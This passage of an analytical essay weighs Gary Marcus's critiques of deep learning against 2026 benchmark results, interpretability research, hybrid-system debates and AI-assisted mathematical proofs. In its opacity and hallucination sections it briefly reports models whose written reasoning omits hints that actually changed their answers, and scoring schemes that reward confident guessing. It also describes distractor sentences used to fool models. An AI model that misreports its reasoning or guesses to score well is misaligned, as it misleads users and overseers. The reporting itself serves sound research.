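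The two OpenAI models were tested on only six systems of each kind, three times each, so small differences in their columns mean little. When Chen and colleagues also required a correct account of the cause, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 43% of all systems, GPT-6.1 Sol on 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 on 17%. Agents failed mainly because they never ran the right experiment. Those that tried a working repair almost always recommended it. The strongest agents had little trouble with simple causal questions about data, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered all 50 correctly.

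Marcus's seventh concern was wrong if it meant that a neural network cannot represent causes, but the best agents still find a hidden cause by experiment less than half the time.

### Opacity

Marcus wrote that developers can identify a value in a neural network only by its position, such as a certain node in a certain layer, whereas variables in ordinary programs have names like "last_character_typed". He thought this opacity was a liability in medical diagnosis and financial trading, where people want to know why a system made a decision, and an obstacle to debugging. He allowed that it might not matter if systems were robust enough.

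The argument over CLADDER shows one drawback of opacity. If researchers could interpret a model's weights, they could check whether it was calculating a causal effect or comparing two numbers. Clarke and colleagues had to infer this by deleting parts of the questions and seeing how the scores changed. They also couldn't check whether the commercial models had been trained on the test, because the developers don't publish their training data.

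Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on a method for following a model's computation on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* explains the method. Researchers train a more readable component to imitate part of the model, then substitute it for that part. They run a prompt through this "replacement model" and draw a graph of which internal features influenced which others on the way to the answer. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It reports that the same prompt in three languages activates similar circuits, a finding Willison highlights in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. This overlap suggests the model represents part of the meaning separately from the wording.

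This is far more than anyone could see inside a network in 2017. Still, the graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original, and Anthropic's researchers got a satisfying explanation for only a minority of the prompts they tried.

Reasoning models write out their steps in English, which can help a reader find mistakes, but the steps are not a full record of what produced the answer. Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by putting hints about the answer into the prompts. When a model changed its answer to follow a hint, its written reasoning usually didn't mention the hint.

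The fifth concern therefore still stands, because researchers can partly explain some of a model's answers but cannot take an arbitrary answer and reliably say why the model gave it.

### A changing world

Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels from people's Google searches. It worked very well at first, then completely missed the peak of the 2013 season. It had learned a correlation between searches and illness, which lasts only as long as people keep searching for the same reasons. Marcus thought there was a good chance that deep learning would fail in the same way in tasks such as predicting share prices.

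LLMs have a version of this problem. Their weights normally stay fixed after training, so their training gives them no information about events after a certain date, called the knowledge cut-off. Developers get round this by letting the model search the web while it answers. The search results are added to the prompt, and the model uses them through in-context learning. For plain facts, such as who won last week's election, this works as long as the search finds a good page and the model uses that page over what it learned in training.

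An LLM with search can also use information that Flu Trends never had. If a frightening news report sends healthy people to look up flu symptoms, an LLM that reads the news can take the report into account, while a formula based on search counts registers only the increase in searches.

A model does not retain what it learns this way. Its weights don't change, so in the next conversation it has to work out the same thing again unless the harness has saved notes. Notes are an imperfect substitute for learning. In Chen and colleagues' repair test, agents saw only their latest result and whatever they had written down on the previous turn, unless they ran code on the stored data. Some models had difficulty keeping track of evidence, which noticeably affected their results. An employee would get better at repairing greenhouses over a year, but an agent with fixed weights would start its hundredth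 repair with the same skill as its first, plus any notes.

Forecasting is a stricter test of Marcus's point, because no search can find the outcome of an event that hasn't happened. ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, published its first results in 2024, and expert human forecasters beat the best LLM. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how well today's best systems forecast.

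The eighth concern, that deep learning presumes a largely stable world, still applies to a model's weights, but search has made it much less of a problem in practice when the change is a new fact that someone has written down.

### Answers that cannot be fully trusted

In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang ran the experiment behind much of Marcus's ninth concern. They used SQuAD, a test in which a network reads a passage and marks the words that answer a question. One passage about Super Bowl quarterbacks said that John Elway had led his team to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and a network correctly picked out Elway's name. Jia and Liang then added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the passage. No human reader would think this sentence about another player in another game changed the answer, but the network then answered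 incorrectly. Across sixteen models, added sentences of this kind cut average accuracy from 75% to 36%. The networks had apparently learned to look for words that resembled the question.

Later researchers have also misled stronger models by adding irrelevant text. GSM-NoOp (2024) used school arithmetic problems with added remarks that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, and LLMs often included them in the calculation. In 2025 another group misled reasoning models by adding irrelevant sentences about cats to mathematics problems. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), which compared the causal judgments of more than 20 LLMs with those of people, cites evidence that irrelevant context can shift a model's judgment and that writing out reasoning steps sometimes reduces this effect.

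Deleting a single word can also change whether a model answers correctly. Clarke and colleagues took individual CLADDER questions, deleted one word or word fragment at a time, and gave each version to GPT-5.2 100 times. The model answered one question correctly every time, but got it wrong nearly every time after they cut "hard" from "hard-working". It answered an almost identical question correctly only 8% of the time, and deleting any of several unimportant words raised that to nearly 100%. They seem to have run this test with the model's reasoning switched off. On questions of the same type, GPT-5.2 scored 75% without reasoning and 99% with it, so the worst of this brittleness may not affect the reasoning version.

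Marcus's other examples came from image recognition. Networks had mistaken yellow and black stripes for school buses and a parking sign covered in stickers for a full refrigerator. He noted that four years of research had produced no robust solution. Researchers have since made networks harder to fool by adding such doctored images to the training data, but the networks can still be fooled.

LLMs brought a new form of untrustworthy answer, the hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) partly blames how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-five chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits when it doesn't know.

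In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) gave twelve agents a story, a table of data and questions about cause and effect. In one story, the type of soil affects both whether farmers irrigate and how much earth washes away, but nobody has measured the soil type. A missing measurement like this can make the size of an effect impossible to work out, and agents then got credit for declining to answer. All twelve identified what caused what in the stories with almost no errors. Yet some that answered nearly every answerable question correctly declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. GPT-6 Astra was the best at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

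The agents were also too sure of their numbers. The ranges they gave, which were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, did so less often. In three quarters of the misses, the range was centred in the right place but was too narrow, so someone using the estimate would have a roughly correct figure but overestimate its precision.

Marcus's ninth concern still holds, although it now takes more effort to fool the best models and they are right far more often.

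### Engineering without guarantees

Marcus based his tenth concern on a 2014 essay by Google engineers that called machine learning "the high-interest credit card of technical debt". Technical debt is the future work that programmers create when they take a quick solution now. With machine learning, a team can soon have something that works on the cases it has tried. The extra work comes later, when new data don't resemble the old or the team builds the system into a larger one. Marcus also cited the researcher Léon Bottou's comparison with aircraft engines. Engineers build an engine from simpler parts whose performance they can guarantee, but they have no such guarantee when they build on a trained network.

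A process can be unreliable even when each step is right 95% of the time. If it needs 20 such steps in a row, errors are independent, and nobody catches them, it will succeed only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

Companies have nevertheless built a great deal on LLMs. Programmers use coding agents such as Claude Code every day, and these agents write software, run it and correct their own mistakes. Code suits them because a wrong program often fails visibly, so the agent can try again. Marcus wrote in his heading only that deep learning is "difficult to engineer with", but this was too gloomy as a prediction about useful products.

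Leban and colleagues' results show what the missing guarantee means in practice. Their agents also worked by writing and running code, and crashes and other tool failures were the smallest source of error. The more serious mistakes were in the analysis, where a program can run perfectly and still print a wrong conclusion. The researchers gave each agent the same hard exam three times. On its 97 questions with a definite right answer, including those where the agent should decline, the results were:

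| Agent | Right at least once in three runs | Right in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.8% | 86.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.7% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.7% | 63.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 89.7% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 75.3% | 32.0% |

The first column shows what an agent can do, and the second is closer to what an engineer can count on. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 are level in the first column but more than 17 points apart in the second, so the newer agent is better almost entirely because it is more consistent. On a smaller set of tasks that three of the agents attempted ten times each, GPT-6 Astra's yes-or-no answers hardly varied, but its numerical estimates did. For all three agents, the worst of several attempts at an estimate had about ten times the error of the best.

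A team can use such measurements to estimate how often an agent will fail on tasks like those in the test, but not to predict which answers will be wrong or how the agent will behave on other kinds of tasks. Engineers can often compensate by checking the output with ordinary tests, as they do with code. Where no such check exists, Marcus's tenth concern applies to agents in 2026 much as it did to networks in 2017.

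## Marcus's own scorekeeping and the argument over hybrid systems

Marcus graded his own record in 2024 and 2025. Both times he assessed *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a March 2022 magazine essay that drew far more ridicule than the 2018 paper. In it he argued that training bigger networks on more data would not be enough to reach general intelligence, and he recommended hybrid systems. He did not go through the 2018 paper's ten concerns in either assessment.

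### Marcus's report cards

Marcus's first grading, *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), covers about twenty statements from the essay. He marks most of them "still true", the rest as pending or still a concern, and none as wrong. He calls the essay "right on the money" but would soften its title slightly, because progress in some directions doesn't mean progress in all.

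Many of the statements were so vague that they were hard to disprove. For example, "Current deep-learning systems frequently succumb to stupid errors" gives no error rate, so it could stay true even if errors became much rarer. A few were more specific, such as Marcus's reply to Geoffrey Hinton, a deep learning pioneer who had predicted in 2016 that the technology would replace radiologists. Marcus said it had not replaced a single one. Nobody can verify that exact claim, but Hinton's prediction had clearly failed by 2024, when hospitals in the United States and Britain were short of radiologists.

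Marcus graded himself too generously on driverless cars. He had warned that tens of billions of dollars might be wasted if scaling did not produce safe autonomous driving. In March 2024 he marked this "pending/still true" and added that there was "still no commercial rollout". But Waymo had been selling driverless rides to the public in Phoenix since 2020 and in San Francisco since 2023. These services were small, but they were a commercial rollout. Marcus was right that several other companies had failed or declined.

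He claimed vindication again in February 2025, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months … have vindicated “Deep learning is hitting a wall”*. His best point was that prominent people in the industry, including Microsoft's chief executive, now agreed that scaling laws were only observed trends that might not continue. A weaker point was that there had been just one more giant leap since the essay, which he admitted the essay had not predicted. He also conceded that he had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for searching the web and writing reports, might work.

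Marcus counted reasoning models in his favour because developers needed a new technique besides making LLMs bigger. This supports the 2022 essay, but it offers little support for the 2018 paper's claim that deep learning needs to be supplemented with other methods. Reasoning models are still neural networks, so most of the new technique came from within deep learning.

### The claim that hybrids won

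By July 2025 Marcus had gone further, arguing in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that AI companies had adopted his remedy without admitting it. Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with symbol manipulation. OpenAI's o3, for example, could write and run a program in Python, a symbolic system, while working on an answer.

Marcus tried this with crosswords. ChatGPT, apparently working without code, gave "REACT" as an answer where the letters in the grid spelled "RCRCT". When o3 used code, it quickly built correct grids. Marcus also cited a chart from xAI's Grok 4 launch showing scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard benchmark. Extra training brought diminishing returns, while tools raised the score sharply. This is good evidence that tools help, but it doesn't show that the network contributed little.

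Marcus went further in April 2026, after the source code of Anthropic's coding agent leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he said that the advance was Claude Code, and that it was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. His evidence was print.ts, which he described as a 3,167-line "kernel" at the centre of the program. It has 486 branch points, where the program chooses what to do next, and IF-THEN rules nested up to 12 levels deep. He wrote that Anthropic had used classical symbolic AI here because it could not rely on an LLM to match patterns.

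Marcus gave no example of a pattern that the file matches. Claude Code has a "print mode", which lets people run the agent from a script without its usual interactive screen, and print.ts probably implements it. Such code typically starts the model, passes messages back and forth, handles interruptions and errors, and prints the result, all of which requires many branches. If print.ts does this, it isn't where Claude Code works out how to fix a user's program. The code's length isn't a sign of sophistication either. One reader commented under the essay that a single function of more than 3,000 lines showed poor programming, and Marcus called the symbolic part "a mess".

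Results on the ARC-AGI-3 games better show how much the surrounding software matters. The adapted setup raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 percentage points. Newer models had made a larger difference, raising the best score on the standard setup by almost 80 points in eight months. Coding may be different, but Marcus offered no such comparison for Claude Code.

### Four meanings of "hybrid"

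In section 5.2 of the 2018 paper, Marcus proposed using deep learning for perception and symbolic systems for inference and abstraction. In his later examples, he uses "hybrid" in at least four senses, some much closer to this proposal than others.

In the strictest sense, a hybrid is a network with variables and operations built into it. Marcus calls for this in Section 5.2 because he thought it could be extremely valuable to give neural networks operations like those of a microprocessor. The main LLM developers have not done this. An LLM may have learned something that works like a variable, but its designers did not build it in. Lake and Baroni's transformer learned to combine new words without added symbolic machinery, which suggests that developers may not need to add any.

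A network that calls symbolic tools, such as o3 with Python, also fits the proposal fairly well. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, calls such a system obviously neurosymbolic in a post that Marcus quotes. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry fits even more closely. Its neural network suggests a point or line to add to a geometry problem, and a symbolic program deduces what follows.

Marcus had thought neural networks were bad at abstraction, but when o3 writes a program, the network does much of the abstraction by choosing the variables and the procedure. Python then carries out the steps without error, which makes up for the network's weakness at long, exact procedures. The same division of work appeared in the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi, where models could write a correct program but could not reliably list the moves.

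Claude Code's IF-THEN rules are ordinary software around a neural network. Almost every neural network in use has such software, and Section 5.2 of Marcus's paper doesn't propose it. The Breakout agent he criticized in 2018 needed a program to show it the screen and carry out its moves. If such software is enough to make a system a hybrid, many of the systems whose failures he originally listed were already hybrids.

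The remaining sense of "hybrid" concerns training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used a "rule-based reward system" to train its reasoning model R1. For some kinds of question, a program checked whether an answer was right, and reinforcement learning made the model more likely to produce answers that passed. Marcus wrote, "Neurosymbolic for the win!" But those rules do not run when the finished model answers a question, and section 5.2 does not propose using rules this way. This definition would also make the Breakout agent a hybrid, because it learned from the game's score, which a program calculated, yet the agent was Marcus's best example of a network that could not transfer its skill.

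Critics object that the term "hybrid" has become so broad that Marcus's claim about hybrid systems can't be proved wrong. If any conventional code makes a system a hybrid, he can credit the code with every success and blame the network for every failure. He comes close to this with Claude Code, crediting the symbolic part for the advance and recommending more work in the same direction to address the "jagged" results that remain. Belle and Marcus themselves call the field a "broad church" in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*.

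Some critics add that Marcus used to call LLMs the wrong approach and now praises systems built on them. Marcus replies that he never wanted to abandon deep learning, and he quotes the 2018 paper's description of it as a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers and wrenches. The quotation settles that charge in his favour, but it leaves open what result would count against hybrids. The narrower claim that a model does better on exact procedures with symbolic tools than without them could be proved wrong, and the evidence for it is good.

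Some deep learning researchers reject the hybrid approach. According to Scientific American, LeCun has called neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that adding a symbolic, "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". He was applying what he calls the bitter lesson, that general methods which use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. This is a strong argument against writing rules of grammar or physics into a network, but a much weaker one against giving a model Python, which contains no theory of the problem and leaves the model to write the program.

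### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a hard test for both sides. Marcus thought deep learning was poorly suited to the long, exact reasoning that proofs need, but mathematicians can also check proofs with symbolic software.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers.

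Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubted that it would generalize. He stressed that an exceptional mathematician had guided the work for months, and argued that it depended heavily on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Fields such as biology and business have nothing comparable. He compared the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world chess champion, which led to little outside chess. He also repeated Alpöge's statement that a written version would run to 250,000 pages. Alpöge admitted the next day that this was a joke, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the length at 60,000 pages.

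Alpöge's guidance matters to whether AI can do such work alone, but it offers little evidence about whether neural networks need symbolic machinery, because a human adviser is not a symbolic program. Alpöge also did not lead throughout, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the mathematician's own account that Claude was far ahead near the end.

OpenAI's results from October are a better test of what a model can do with little guidance. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean, reports that about 45% of the papers came with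 computer-checkable proof code. The rest did not, so the model was often producing ordinary written mathematics.

Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI says the models found the proof on 18 October and put it into Lean the next day. Anthropic describes a similar sequence for an earlier result on the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude wrote up its findings as a paper, and two mathematicians examined them while another employee worked with Claude on the Lean version.

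Lean's contribution depends on when a model uses it. If Lean only checks a finished proof, it adds certainty but no ideas. If the model uses Lean during the search to find which steps fail and then tries again, the system is a hybrid in a strong sense. The Riemann proof probably used Lean this way, since Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code and 17 million correct lines would be hard to write without constant checking. The local smoothing proof is evidence that a model can also find a major result before it has a checked version, though that model may have learned from Lean during training or used it on parts of the problem.

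OpenAI has not published enough to settle the matter. The day after the October release, Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, complained that the company had not disclosed its procedure or the model's architecture, training and failure rate. Outsiders could not tell whether the model had written each proof in one attempt or revised it using feedback from Lean. The figure of about 4,000 problems gives a partial idea of the failure rate, since it implies that the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. Marcus wrote that the system could be a real step towards general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data with "no generality whatsoever". He described the uncertainty fairly, but it also means he cannot yet count these proofs as a success for hybrid systems.

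The comparison with Deep Blue is weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers questions on almost any subject. Marcus argues more carefully that these methods work best where a computer can verify the answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, partly agrees. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". They disagree about what can be tested. Marcus points to business and robotics, where checking is difficult, while Yudkowsky thinks AI research itself can be tested.

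### Outside scorings

In March 2026 the programmer David Goldblatt published scores for the claims in Marcus's newsletter. According to *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, Goldblatt's project extracted 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts going back to May 2022 and had Claude and ChatGPT grade them. Marcus did best on specific technical criticisms. The evidence supported 57% of his 120 claims about hallucinations and contradicted 41% of his 63 claims about an AI bubble, according to figures Goldblatt gave in a discussion on Frontpage, which mirrors the forum Hacker News.

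The overall result means very little. In the same discussion, Goldblatt conceded that the main dataset includes no evidence for individual verdicts, that no human had checked them, and that using AI models to judge claims about AI models is circular. Goldblatt called it closer to "a structured first draft than a final verdict". Many of the claims were also too easy. One claim counted as supported was that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. The dataset starts four years after the 2018 paper, so it doesn't test the ten concerns directly.

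Marcus and his critics disagreed on how to score even a fairly specific prediction. He predicted that 2024 would bring "no massive advance" and "no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5". Critics marked this wrong because the first reasoning models appeared that year. Marcus insisted that he had named GPT-5 as his yardstick and that OpenAI had not released it. He was right about GPT-5, but reasoning models turned out to be the more important development, and his broader prediction of "no massive advance" missed them.

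A LessWrong post from February 2025, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, criticized his choice of examples. Marcus had published problems that GPT-2 got wrong, and GPT-3 later solved most of them. He then listed 15 that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 solved most of those. In 2025 he asked the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o, for a table of American states with their populations and incomes, and it left several states out. In the post, o1, a reasoning model already available for $20 a month, listed all 50 when given the same request.

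This was an informal check of a few prompts, and some later models may have seen Marcus's published examples in training. It also doesn't show that o1 was reliable in general. But the criticism is fair, because an older model's mistake is poor evidence about the limits of deep learning if a newer neural network doesn't make it.

### The AI winter that has not come

In the 2018 paper, Marcus warned that hype could lead to another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding like the one in the 1970s. He thought driverless cars might trigger one if they proved unsafe or never achieved full autonomy. For years, companies missed their deadlines for driverless cars and several gave up, but funding for AI kept growing.

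Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Their plans for 2026, as Fortune reported them in October, total up to $740 billion, much of it for AI data centres. Investors who took the warning as a forecast for the next few years would have missed the largest boom in the field's history.

Marcus gave no date, and a boom of this size could still end badly. In his November essay on the Riemann proof, he wrote that AI was still not profitable enough to justify the investment.
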